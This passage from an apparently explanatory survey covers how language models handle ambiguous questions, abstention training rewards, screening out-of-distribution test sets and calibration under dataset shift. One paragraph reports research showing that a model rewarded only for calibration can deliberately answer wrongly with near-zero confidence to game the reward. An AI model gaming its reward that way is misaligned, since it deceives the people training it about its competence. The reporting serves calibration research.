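| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Nine of the ten models identified more than half of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but none asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of them or refused to answer more than 1.7%. Su and Cardie call this "knowing but not showing" and suggest that training rewards direct answers more than admissions of uncertainty.

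There is stronger evidence that models don't ask for clarification than that they recognize ambiguity. Most of them also called many unambiguous questions ambiguous. The average of their accuracies on ambiguous and unambiguous questions was 62% for Claude Sonnet, the best model, and 51% for Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o called 65% of the disambiguated rewrites ambiguous. Some of these apparent errors may reflect second meanings that AmbigQA's annotators missed, but calling nearly every question ambiguous doesn't show that a model recognizes ambiguity.

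Claude Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so slightly more on unambiguous questions than on ambiguous ones. Only Claude Sonnet both asked at a noticeable rate and showed a clear difference between the two types of question, and it asked on just 2.3% of ambiguous questions.

With retrieved passages, the models answered more accurately and asked for clarification less often. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on unambiguous questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. On ambiguous questions, Claude Haiku's rate of asking for clarification fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%. The passages mostly made models more likely to call a question unambiguous, perhaps because any supporting passage makes a question look answerable. They did not consistently help models recognize ambiguous questions.

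Even a model that tried to cover every meaning would often have failed, because without passages, no model answered all the rewrites correctly for more than 21.6% of the ambiguous questions. Compared with people, the models too often attributed ambiguity to several people or things sharing a name, and too rarely to unclear scope.

The small percentages depend on gpt-5-nano's labels, which are not fully consistent. It labelled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, 0.3% as containing a clarifying question and none as containing a refusal. At least 99.2% should therefore have been labelled as containing only an answer, but the published figure is 91.7%. Errors of this size would not change the conclusion that models rarely asked for clarification, but they might change the ranking of models by how often they asked.

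All ten models are older than today's. It is also unclear which Claude models Su and Cardie used, because the text names version 3.5 while an appendix table lists version 4.5.

### Newer models and simulated users

Newer models also tend to answer immediately. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in conversations with a simulated user. They turned 1,142 ambiguous AmbigQA questions into 3,649 cases, one for each meaning. The simulated user had one meaning in mind and could reveal only the details that distinguish it from the others. If the model answered for a different meaning, the user corrected it and the conversation continued for up to ten turns.

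Without any instructions about ambiguity, Claude Opus 4.6 made an average of 0.88 wrong assumptions per conversation and GPT-5.4 made 0.81. The share of "clean" conversations, meaning those with no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions, was 30.5% and 31.8% respectively. These rates are about the same as the 31.3% of cases (1,142 of 3,649) in which a model that never asked and always assumed one fixed meaning would be right about the meaning.

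Dutta and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 different instructions:

| Instruction | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Clean conversations | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% | 63.5% |
| Ask when the question is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% | 59.8% |
| Detailed guidance on when and what to ask | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% | 64.7% |

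The simple instruction to ask prevented most wrong assumptions but more than doubled the average conversation length, from 1.9 to 4.2 turns. For example, a model might keep drawing finer distinctions within a point the user had already settled. The detailed guidance, based on recurring mistakes in 600 earlier conversations, produced more clean conversations, but GPT-5.4 still made a wrong assumption in most cases where it could have asked.

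Direct answers score worse on the test than they would in real use, because the test gives every meaning the same weight. A model that sensibly answers for the most common meaning is wrong whenever the simulated user has a rare one in mind. Dutta and colleagues also treat a list of answers as separate assumptions, so the test cannot show whether listing the answers would have been the best reply.

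Baan and colleagues tried to improve a model's choice of reply by showing it ten of its own sampled answers. They told it to ask for clarification if the samples reflected different interpretations of the question, and to abstain if they contradicted each other on the facts. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 40.1% to 42.8% with the instructions alone, and to between 58.8% and 63.8%, depending on the prompt, when it also saw the samples. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 59.1% to 67.4% with the instructions alone, and to at most 69.8% with the samples.

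These accuracies exclude questions on which a model abstained, and Qwen3-14B improved mainly by abstaining. The models still had trouble distinguishing when to ask for clarification from when to abstain. When Tang and colleagues tested one version of the method against their own rule, that version usually did little better than choosing the same action every time.

### Training a model to abstain

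*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes R-Tuning, a method that trains a model to abstain by showing it examples. The model first answers the training questions. Each training example then consists of the reference answer followed by "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. Evaluators treat "unsure" as an abstention.

The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different responses and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. TruthRL gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a separate reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns zero, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A clarifying question would earn −1 unless the grader accepted it as an abstention, so this kind of training can teach a model not to ask.

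The penalty for wrong answers has to be large enough to make the model abstain, but it can easily be too large. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports training runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics problems. At a quarter of the penalty at which answering every problem would break even, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of problems. At four times that penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had previously solved in all eight attempts. The higher penalty implied a confidence threshold of about 0.90, so the model should still have answered the problems it solved reliably.

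*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) explains how a model can drift toward answering nothing instead of learning which questions to answer. A model that starts by answering almost everything loses points on average, so training makes it less likely to answer in general. Once it very rarely answers, the KL term that should pull it back toward its original behavior becomes too weak to do so.

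The opposite problem occurs when a model never abstains during training, so there are no abstentions to reinforce. Terven and colleagues gave a correct answer $1-t$ points, a wrong answer $-t$ and an abstention zero, where $t$ is the confidence threshold in the prompt. Their method, like many current ones, samples several responses to each question and compares their rewards. If all of the responses are answers, raising $t$ lowers every reward by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same.

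The table shows this calculation for eight responses, with the group's average reward subtracted. Training makes a response more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

| Responses | Threshold | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 correct, 3 wrong | 0.65 | +0.375 | −0.625 | none sampled |
| 5 correct, 3 wrong | 0.85 | +0.375 | −0.625 | none sampled |
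| 5 correct, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | 0.65 | +0.294 | −0.706 | −0.056 |
| 5 correct, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | 0.85 | +0.269 | −0.731 | +0.119 |

With a single abstention in the group, the threshold determines whether training encourages or discourages abstaining. Without one, the threshold has no effect.

Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B in four ways, varying the number of responses compared, the mix of thresholds and whether the penalty followed the threshold in the prompt. Each run used 504 questions, and they repeated each version three times. They tested the results on TriviaQA at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used in training:

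| Method | Average score | Answer coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in the prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Best of the four trained versions | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| Original model, filtered by recalibrated P(True) | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Original model, filtered by a trained selector | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% |

Training made the model far more cautious, but the best version barely beat the score of zero for always abstaining and did worse than both filters. The differences among the four versions were inconclusive, and their direction varied between repeated runs. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by 2.0 percentage points when the training penalty had depended on the threshold, and by 2.2 points when it had been fixed. The model had apparently learned to abstain more in general, not to follow the threshold. (On NQ-Open,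 even the trained selector scored below always abstaining.)

### Following a confidence target

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, put a randomly chosen threshold $t$ in each training prompt and set the penalty for a wrong answer to $t/(1-t)$. The model abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the threshold, and it abstained too often even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

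He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to a common step in the training algorithm. After subtracting the group's average reward, the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If a share $\rho$ of the responses gets the higher of two rewards, the results are always

$$A_{\text{high}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}},\qquad A_{\text{low}}=-\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

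In a group of only wrong answers and abstentions, the size of the penalty no longer affects training, so abstaining is encouraged equally strongly at a target of 0.1 and at 0.9. The target affects training only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

RLEC leaves out the division. A few questions with high targets can then dominate training, because the penalty $p/(1-p)$ grows without limit as the target $p$ approaches 1. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a question by $(1-p)^b$. Answering still has a higher expected reward than abstaining in the same cases, since the rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions all shrink by the same factor. The exponent $b$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the differences between targets are large at first and the updates become more stable later.

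He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 30,000 mathematics and general knowledge questions and tested them on eight benchmarks. Raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention by the smaller model, which has 4 billion parameters, from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the target, but at 0.9 its accuracy was still about nine points too low.

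When they restored the division, the model behaved almost the same at every target. It also failed to distinguish the targets during training when $b$ was always 1. Terven and colleagues used the same rewards as that version, which may help explain their results, though they also trained on far fewer questions.

Another option is to reward the model for stating its confidence accurately and leave the decision to a program outside the model. Wu and colleagues derive such a reward by averaging over all thresholds. Suppose a model states confidence $c$, and $y$ is 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Using the rewards $1-t$ and $-t$ from above, it earns $y-t$ at every threshold below $c$ and nothing at higher ones, so the average is

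$$\int_0^c (y-t)\,dt = cy-\frac{c^2}{2}$$

If the answer is correct with probability $q$, the expected reward is highest when $c=q$. Doubling the reward gives $y-(c-y)^2$, which is one point for a correct answer, minus the squared error used in the Brier score.

The reward needs to include a point for correctness. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that a model rewarded only for calibration can gain by answering wrongly on purpose and stating a confidence near zero. The same can happen if the squared error has too much weight. With a weight of $k$ on the error, a model that is right with probability $q$ and states $q$ as its confidence gets an average reward of $q-kq(1-q)$. At $k=2$ and $q=0.3$ that is −0.12, which is worse than the zero it would get for a deliberate mistake with zero confidence.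 When $k$ is at most 1, a deliberate mistake never gives a higher average reward.

None of these rewards teaches a model when to ask. Berant and colleagues teach this by simulating conversations in which the prompt states the penalty for each question and each extra word. They then train the model on the sequence of actions that earned the highest average reward. The trained models adapted properly to the penalties, even ones not used in training, but models that only saw the penalties in a prompt did not. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) finds that rewarding good questions is not enough. Without a separate bonus for asking at the right time, the model asked much less often and more often answered its own questions.

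### Missing information and missing knowledge

AbstentionBench, a benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, tests abstention more directly than AmbigQA. It includes underspecified questions and questions with false premises, which a model is supposed to leave unanswered. A direct answer to an underspecified question can therefore fail on AbstentionBench, whereas AmbigQA would accept a similar answer if it fit any of the listed meanings. The stricter rule makes sense when no meaning is a reasonable default, but it would penalize a model for naming the host country when asked where the World Cup will be. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites Kirichenko and colleagues for the finding that fine-tuning can weaken a model's ability to abstain.

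AA-Omniscience, one of the eight benchmarks in the RLEC experiments, tests factual knowledge across many subjects. Training can reduce guessing on its questions without making it worthwhile to answer. The larger of He and colleagues' models, with 30 billion parameters, answered 20% of the questions correctly when required to answer them all. RLEC raised the model's average score, which penalizes mistakes according to the target accuracy, from −0.198 with ordinary training to −0.015, still below the zero it would have scored by always abstaining. On average, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 21 percentage points below the target, while on school mathematics there was no shortfall.

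These results concern missing knowledge. A model that rarely guesses at obscure facts might still answer an ambiguous question as if it had only one meaning. It may have every relevant fact and no basis for lowering its confidence in the answer.

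## Choosing and screening test sets outside the training data

To test whether confidence stays calibrated on new kinds of questions, developers need an out-of-distribution test set, which differs in source, topic, format or difficulty from the data they used to tune the confidence. Datasets usually differ in several of these ways at once, and faulty questions or grades can make confidence look miscalibrated, so the choice of test set can determine whether the confidence appears calibrated.

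### What can differ between datasets

The source of a dataset affects how its questions are worded, even when the topics are the same. TriviaQA's questions come from quiz writers, who know the answer and usually try to write a question that only this answer fits. NQ-Open's questions come from search queries typed by people who don't know the answer.

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) separately examined three other differences between training and test questions: subject matter, answer format and whether a question has a known answer. To test format, they used questions from MMLU, an exam benchmark covering 57 subjects, with and without the answer options. This keeps the topic constant but not the accuracy, because a model can guess or eliminate options when they are shown.

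Most test sets differ from the training data in several ways at once. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) used mathematics problems to train models to state their confidence, then tested them on GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A rise in calibration error between such datasets would not show whether topic, format or difficulty caused it.

Confidence that is well calibrated on one dataset can be badly calibrated on another just because the model's accuracy differs. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, used four sets of factual questions with short answers. Qwen3-14B answered 73% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, 44% on NQ-Open, 27% on EntityQuestions and 7% on SimpleQA. A constant confidence of 0.73 would therefore have an ECE of zero on TriviaQA and 0.66 on SimpleQA.

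The share of ambiguous questions also affects how closely average confidence matches accuracy. Suppose confidence is 0.10 too high on ambiguous questions and 0.10 too low on clear ones. On a dataset with equal numbers of each, average confidence matches accuracy. If only 16% of the questions are ambiguous, roughly the share that Huang and colleagues' model flagged in TriviaQA, average confidence is about 0.07 too low.

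Datasets with different names can share questions. AmbigQA reuses NQ-Open's questions, so tuning confidence on NQ-Open and testing it on AmbigQA changes the reference answers but not the source or style of the questions. Some test questions may even have been used for tuning, because AmbigQA's development questions come from the training set of the original Natural Questions. ASQA and much of SituatedQA also derive from NQ-Open, so they are not independent tests either.

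Two parts of the same dataset can also differ. NQ-Open's test questions have more reference answers than its development questions (1.8 on average, compared with 1.2). When any reference answer counted, Min and colleagues' model answered 42.0% of the development questions and 42.2% of the test questions correctly. When only the first one counted, accuracy was 38.8% on the development set and 31.1% on the test set.

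It is hard to measure how much two datasets differ. *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples* (2023) uses the drop in a model's performance as one measure. A classifier trained on IMDb film reviews scored 0.90 on other IMDb reviews, 0.87 on Yelp reviews and 0.17 on SST-2, which also consists of text from film reviews. Random guessing between positive and negative would score far higher than 0.17, so the low score may be due to the datasets coding their labels differently. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) instead compares datasets on six measured properties, and using these properties improved predictions of how much models' performance would change.

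### Six checks before testing

There does not appear to be a standard procedure for choosing these test sets. The sequence below combines checks from separate studies. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a related protocol for screening confidence signals rather than datasets.

| Check | Model outputs the evaluator may look at |
|---|---|
| 1. Overlap with the training data | None |
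| 2. Outdated or defective answers | None |
| 3. Reliability of the grader | A sample of answers and grades, with the confidence hidden |
| 4. Accuracy neither near zero nor near one | Grades from a pilot |
| 5. Enough questions | Grades from a pilot |
| 6. Readable confidence | Whether pilot responses contain a score, and how much the scores vary |

Looking at model outputs does not bias the result as long as nobody chooses questions or datasets based on how well the model's confidence matches its correctness. Questions used in a pilot should be left out of the final test.

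The test sets of standard datasets can share many questions and answers with their training sets. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) found that 60% of test answers also appeared in the training set, and that 30% of test questions had a duplicate there. A table in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists the share of duplicated questions as 32.5% for Natural Questions and 33.6% for TriviaQA.

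Duplicated questions are a bigger problem than repeated answers. Many unrelated questions can share an answer such as "France", but a model fine-tuned on a duplicate of a test question may be confident simply because it remembers the answer. Evaluators should search for reworded duplicates as well as exact ones, and keep an ambiguous question and all its rewrites on the same side of the split. Nikas and colleagues kept the share of ambiguous questions equal when they divided AmbigQA's training set, but this does not remove duplicates. Evaluators also cannot tell from the tuning data whether the model saw the questions in its original training.

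**Outdated or defective answers.** In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) searched the web for current answers to the time-sensitive questions in five benchmarks. As of July 2025, the recorded answers were outdated for 24% of the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions and 37% of those in TriviaQA. If a sixth of all questions in Natural Questions were time-sensitive, about 4% of the dataset's answers would be outdated. Some of the apparent changes are probably search errors, since the search was right in only about 90% of the cases that people checked.

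On 24% of the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini gave an up-to-date answer that the grader marked wrong. That is almost every question whose reference answer is outdated. A model released a year before the search could not plausibly have known so many current answers, so inconsistent answer matching probably inflated the figure.

Evaluators can correct or remove outdated questions without seeing any model's answers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured* (2026) describes filters for TriviaQA and SimpleQA that remove questions requiring newer knowledge than the models have, and questions whose answers are date ranges or take the form "either X or Y". Removing questions with alternative answers makes sense for a comparison set of clear questions, but in AmbigQA it would remove the ambiguity the dataset is meant to test.

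Other reference answers were already wrong when the dataset was created. NQ-Open gives John Fitch as the first person inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame, but Fitch was inducted in 2006 and Thomas Edison in 1973. Evaluators should look for such errors in a random sample of questions. If they check only the model's answers that the grader marked wrong, they will find correct answers it rejected but miss wrong answers it accepted, and the model will look less overconfident than it is.

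An unsuitable grader can greatly distort results. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five small models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions, using a grader that read only the first character of each response. When the prompt asked the models to reason before answering, their average measured accuracy fell from 80% to 14%, because the responses began with words such as "Let" or "First". Searching the same responses for the final answer raised measured accuracy to about 76%.

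Free-text answers are harder to grade. In one part of Cacioli's data, a string-matching grader rejected "(1+√5)/2" because the reference answer was "golden ratio". Of the 168 answers marked wrong, 83 were correct.

Xi and colleagues used a language model as the grader and audited it twice. In the first audit, a string comparison flagged 34 of 200 cases. People reviewed these and ten others and found one grading error, but the reported accuracy of 99.5% assumes that the grader was also right in the 156 cases nobody reviewed. In the second audit, 214 of 500 TriviaQA answers did not exactly match a reference. People reviewed all 214 and confirmed 210 of the grades. Correcting the clear mistakes left the ECE unchanged to four decimal places.

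The second audit is good evidence that the grader works on TriviaQA, but weaker evidence that it works on AmbigQA, where it has to compare an answer with several references. The people checking the grades should not see the model's confidence, because a high score might influence their judgment of a doubtful answer.

If a model's accuracy on a test set is very low, there are too few correct answers to study. If a model answers 5% of 1,000 questions correctly, only 50 correct answers can be compared with the wrong ones. A true AUROC of 0.7 would then have a standard error of about 0.04, compared with 0.016 if half the answers were correct. In Xi and colleagues' results for Ministral-3-8B, the margin of error for the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.015 on TriviaQA (66% accuracy) and 0.040 on SimpleQA (6% accuracy).

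Low accuracy also makes some scores look better than they are. At 5% accuracy, even a constant confidence of 0.05 gets a Brier score of 0.048.

A model that answers nearly every question correctly makes too few errors to show how confident it is when wrong. Cacioli calculates how many errors are needed to establish that a model is highly confident in more than 90% of its wrong answers. It takes 35 errors if the model was highly confident in all of them, and 139 if it was highly confident in 95% of them. Ten of the 20 models in the main test made fewer than 35 errors on 452 questions. Evaluators should therefore plan for enough right and wrong answers as well as enough questions.

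A dataset on which the model has very low accuracy may still be worth testing, since overconfidence can do the most harm on hard questions, but it needs more questions. Removing individual questions that the model got wrong changes the accuracy that the confidence is supposed to predict, so it is not a solution.

**Number of questions.** Measuring calibration takes more questions than measuring accuracy, because evaluators divide the answers into groups by confidence. For a group of $n$ answers with accuracy $a$, the standard error of the accuracy is

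$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

A test with 500 questions split into ten equal groups has 50 answers in each group. At 80% accuracy, the standard error of each group's measured accuracy is about 5.7 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points takes 400 answers per group, or 4,000 in total.

This formula is unreliable when accuracy is near 0 or 1, as *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. If all 50 answers in a group are correct, the formula gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, which Cacioli uses, runs from 93% to 100%.

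Small samples also raise ECE, because it adds up absolute gaps, so chance errors in opposite directions do not cancel. Even with perfect calibration, the average absolute gap is about 0.8 times the standard error of a group's accuracy. If every group had 50 answers and an accuracy of about 80%, perfectly calibrated confidence would have an ECE of around 0.045.

Xi and colleagues found an effect of about this size. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. The probe's ECE was 0.0147 on 10,000 TriviaQA answers and 0.0363 on a random subset of 500. In ten further subsets of 500, it ranged from 0.028 to 0.053. The ECE of stated confidence rose only from 0.178 to 0.191, because its real calibration gaps were much larger than the sampling noise. The ECE of stated confidence was therefore about five times the probe's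 on the smaller sample, compared with twelve times on the full set.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) reports a similar pattern on WinoBias, a test of gender bias with 771 examples. For each sample size, it gives the average ECE and its standard deviation over 100 random subsets:

| Examples | Average ECE | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.263 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.026 |
| 250 | 0.242 | 0.015 |
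| 500 | 0.240 | 0.008 |

The last standard deviation is too low for a new set of 500 examples, because subsets of 500 drawn from the same 771 examples overlap heavily. Correcting for the overlap gives about 0.013.

Xi and colleagues had 10,000 answers to 1,000 questions. Because answers to the same question are not independent, they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole questions. AmbigQA's development set has about 1,000 ambiguous and 1,000 unambiguous questions. Dividing each type into ten equal groups leaves about 100 questions per group, which gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points at 80% accuracy. That is enough questions to detect severe miscalibration, but not a gap of one or two points in a single group.

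A pilot run should check that a program can extract a confidence score from most responses. Two studies set the cut-off for this by convention. Karmakar and Chatterjee required a readable score in at least 80% of responses for each combination of model, dataset and prompt. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) excluded combinations in which more than 30% of responses had no readable score.

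The pilot has to use the final prompt, because the prompt can greatly change how often a model gives a readable score. With one prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable score in fewer than 5% of responses on three of Karmakar and Chatterjee's five datasets. With three other prompts, it met the 80% requirement in 12 of 15 prompt-dataset combinations.

The pilot can also show whether the scores vary enough to be useful. Two of the seven models in *Verbal Confidence Saturation* gave no low confidence scores across more than 500 trials, so their confidence could not separate right answers from wrong ones on any dataset. Evaluators should also inspect the raw responses, because some programs fill in a default value when they find no score. For one model in Cacioli's data, 980 of 1,500 confidence values were defaults.

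### Selection leakage

A test is no longer fully out-of-distribution if developers used data from the same datasets to choose their method. Xi and colleagues checked how much this mattered in their own work. They had originally chosen each probe's layer and settings using validation questions from TriviaQA, EntityQuestions and NQ-Open, although they treated the last two as out-of-distribution. The test questions were separate, but the validation questions still showed them which settings worked on those datasets.

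When they repeated the selection using only TriviaQA, the Qwen3-14B probe stayed the same. The Ministral-3-8B probe moved from layer 21 to layer 20, and the strength of the training penalty on large weights changed. Its ECE rose from 0.024 to 0.043 on EntityQuestions and barely changed on NQ-Open (0.108 to 0.106).

The choice of probe can change its ECE several times over. Xi and colleagues conclude that the exact choice matters little, but this is true only in comparison with stated confidence, which was far worse. They identified 40 probes per model that performed about equally well on the TriviaQA validation questions. For Qwen3-14B on EntityQuestions, the worst of the 40 had an ECE of 0.079, compared with 0.014 for the selected probe and 0.529 for stated confidence.

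Choosing a threshold after seeing the results causes a similar problem. Cacioli split 33 models' stated confidence on MMLU into "high" and "low" and tested whether the split distinguished right answers from wrong ones. With the split at 50 on a 100-point scale, 24 models failed, but at least 28 passed when it was at 90 or 95. Cacioli therefore recommends choosing one threshold in advance. Cacioli also changed parts of the protocol after seeing the data, and so calls the results descriptive.

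Registering the analysis in advance, as *Verbal Confidence Saturation* did, makes later changes visible. For an out-of-distribution test, the plan should name the datasets, the reasons for excluding questions and the grading rule. Evaluators should report every dataset that passed the screening, including those on which calibration was poor.

### Separating ambiguity from dataset shift

Evaluators can separate the effect of ambiguity from other differences between datasets by using AmbigQA's labels to split NQ-Open's development questions into ambiguous and unambiguous ones, then adding the disambiguated rewrites as controls. To measure dataset shift too, they can tune one set of confidence scores on NQ-Open training questions and another on TriviaQA. If they use only the NQ-Open training questions labeled unambiguous, neither set will have been tuned on many ambiguous questions.

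The table shows invented results for this design. Each value is average confidence minus accuracy, a measure that, unlike ECE, small samples do not inflate.

| Confidence tuned on | Unambiguous questions | Ambiguous questions | Rewrites of the ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| TriviaQA | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

Tuning on TriviaQA instead of NQ-Open adds 0.08 to overconfidence on the rewrites. Ambiguity adds 0.07 with NQ-Open tuning (0.11 compared with 0.04) and 0.09 with TriviaQA tuning. The model is also more overconfident on the rewrites than on the unambiguous questions, so the two groups of questions differ in ways other than ambiguity.

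The original questions and the rewrites need comparable grading. Suppose a model knows how many career sacks Clay Matthews III has but not how many Clay Matthews Jr. has. Under the any-meaning rule, it can get the original question right but only one of the two rewrites, so removing the ambiguity seems to halve its accuracy. It is fairer to pick one meaning at random, grade the original question against that meaning, and use only the matching rewrite. This also prevents questions with many meanings from dominating the results. However, it gives every meaning the same weight, even though real users would intend some meanings more often than others.

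The rewrites are imperfect controls because a model might answer them correctly using added clues rather than because the question is clearer. For example, one question asks when New York City was founded, and a rewrite adds that the Dutch founded it and initially called it New Amsterdam. Adding similar but unnecessary details to some unambiguous questions would help measure the effect of such clues.

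Differences in difficulty affect the comparison between ambiguous and unambiguous questions even more, because the two groups are about different facts. Evaluators can match the groups by topic and question length. They should not match by whether the tested model answered correctly, since this would select questions using the outcome that confidence is meant to predict.

Label errors make the difference between ambiguous and unambiguous questions look smaller. Suppose 15% of the questions labeled unambiguous have a second meaning that the annotators missed, and 5% of those labeled ambiguous are actually clear. If the errors are otherwise random, a true difference of 0.10 in overconfidence would appear as 0.08. Comparing ambiguous questions with their own rewrites avoids missed meanings in the unambiguous group, but some rewrites may still be ambiguous.

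## Whether calibration learned on one dataset holds on another

Confidence calibrated on one dataset is usually less well calibrated on another, mainly because the model's accuracy changes and its confidence does not change enough to match. Rescaling the scores removes only part of the error. Training a model to state better scores removes more, but calibration is still poor on datasets where the model is almost always wrong.

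### When accuracy changes

A constant confidence of 0.70 fits a dataset where accuracy is 70%, but is 63 percentage points too high where accuracy is 7%. Signals that vary between answers can have the same problem. Suppose that correct answers receive the same spread of scores on both datasets, that wrong answers do too, and that only the share of correct answers differs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with a given score is correct then change by the same factor at every score:

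$$\text{odds}_{\text{new}} = \text{odds}_{\text{old}} \times \frac{a_{\text{new}}/(1-a_{\text{new}})}{a_{\text{old}}/(1-a_{\text{old}})}$$

$a_{\text{old}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$ are the model's accuracies on the two datasets. For accuracies of 0.70 and 0.07, the factor is 0.032. A calibrated confidence of 0.95 on the first dataset corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. Multiplying these odds by the factor gives 0.61 to 1 on the second dataset, so the confidence there should be 0.38.

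To apply this correction, a developer would need graded answers from the new dataset to measure accuracy there. Without a correction, calibration carries over only if the scores fall in line with accuracy on harder questions. Answers scored 0.8 are then right 80% of the time on both datasets, and the harder dataset has fewer of them.

### Limits of rescaling

The usual way to recalibrate scores is to fit a function that maps each score to the accuracy observed at that score. Isotonic regression can fit any function that never decreases, while Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. Neither can move a right answer above a wrong one that had a higher score, so the ranking of the answers and the AUROC stay the same, apart from ties.

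Xi and colleagues fitted an isotonic function to Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on TriviaQA, which reduced ECE there from 0.178 to 0.013. They then applied the same function to EntityQuestions, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. Average ECE on these three datasets fell from 0.542 to 0.274, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.715 to 0.714. Testing only on TriviaQA would therefore have greatly understated the calibration error remaining on the other datasets.

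Terven and colleagues found a similar failure with P(True). They fitted a Platt-style curve to 500 TriviaQA answers from the same model and used it unchanged on NQ-Open. They rescaled the scores of their trained selector, which had learned from 8,000 graded TriviaQA answers, in the same way. If the confidence were calibrated, the answers released at a threshold of 0.65 would be right more than 65% of the time:

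| Test set | Threshold | Rescaled P(True): questions answered | Rescaled P(True): answers correct | Selector: questions answered | Selector: answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | 40% | 77% | 41% | 84% |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.1% | 100% (2 answers) | 21% | 89% |
| NQ-Open | 0.65 | 21% | 37% | 15% | 54% |
| NQ-Open | 0.85 | 0.2% | 0% (1 answer) | 4% | 66% |

Both systems met the thresholds on TriviaQA and missed them on NQ-Open. The selector did better because it ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.787 on NQ-Open compared with 0.648 for P(True). Adding the selector's 8,000 training answers to the data used to fit P(True)'s curve did not help, so the extra labels alone do not explain the difference.

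Rescaling improved the Brier score of P(True) on NQ-Open from 0.544 to 0.237. But the results above are consistent with about a quarter of the answers being correct, and if so, a constant confidence of 0.25 would have scored about 0.19, better than the rescaled P(True). The selector scored 0.172.

Exact-match grading accounts for some of the shortfall on NQ-Open. In a review of 150 responses from the two datasets, 40 correct answers had been marked wrong, 19 of them on NQ-Open. Correcting the reviewed grades raised the selector's average score on NQ-Open from −0.012 to −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether the selector did better or worse than always abstaining.

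### Teaching a model to state a probe's estimate

Xi and colleagues replaced the source of the stated confidence instead of rescaling it. They began with the probe described earlier, a linear model that calculates its estimate $p$ from the activations $h$ at the last token before the answer:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ were fitted to about 10,000 graded TriviaQA responses. For Qwen3-14B, the probe had an ECE of 0.078 on NQ-Open and 0.075 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.436 and 0.661 for stated confidence. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, was not consistently better.

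People who use a model through a text interface cannot see its activations, so they cannot run a probe. The next steps therefore teach the model to write the probe's estimate itself:

1. Sample 20 responses to each of 15,000 TriviaQA training questions. Each response consists of reasoning, an answer and a confidence score from 1 to 100.
2. Replace the score with the probe's estimate, both after the answer and wherever the reasoning mentions it. In one example, the model named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The correct answer is Glasgow. The new score was 66, and the wrong answer stayed as it was.
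3. Have another language model rate whether the tone of the reasoning fits the new score, and keep one response per question with the top rating.
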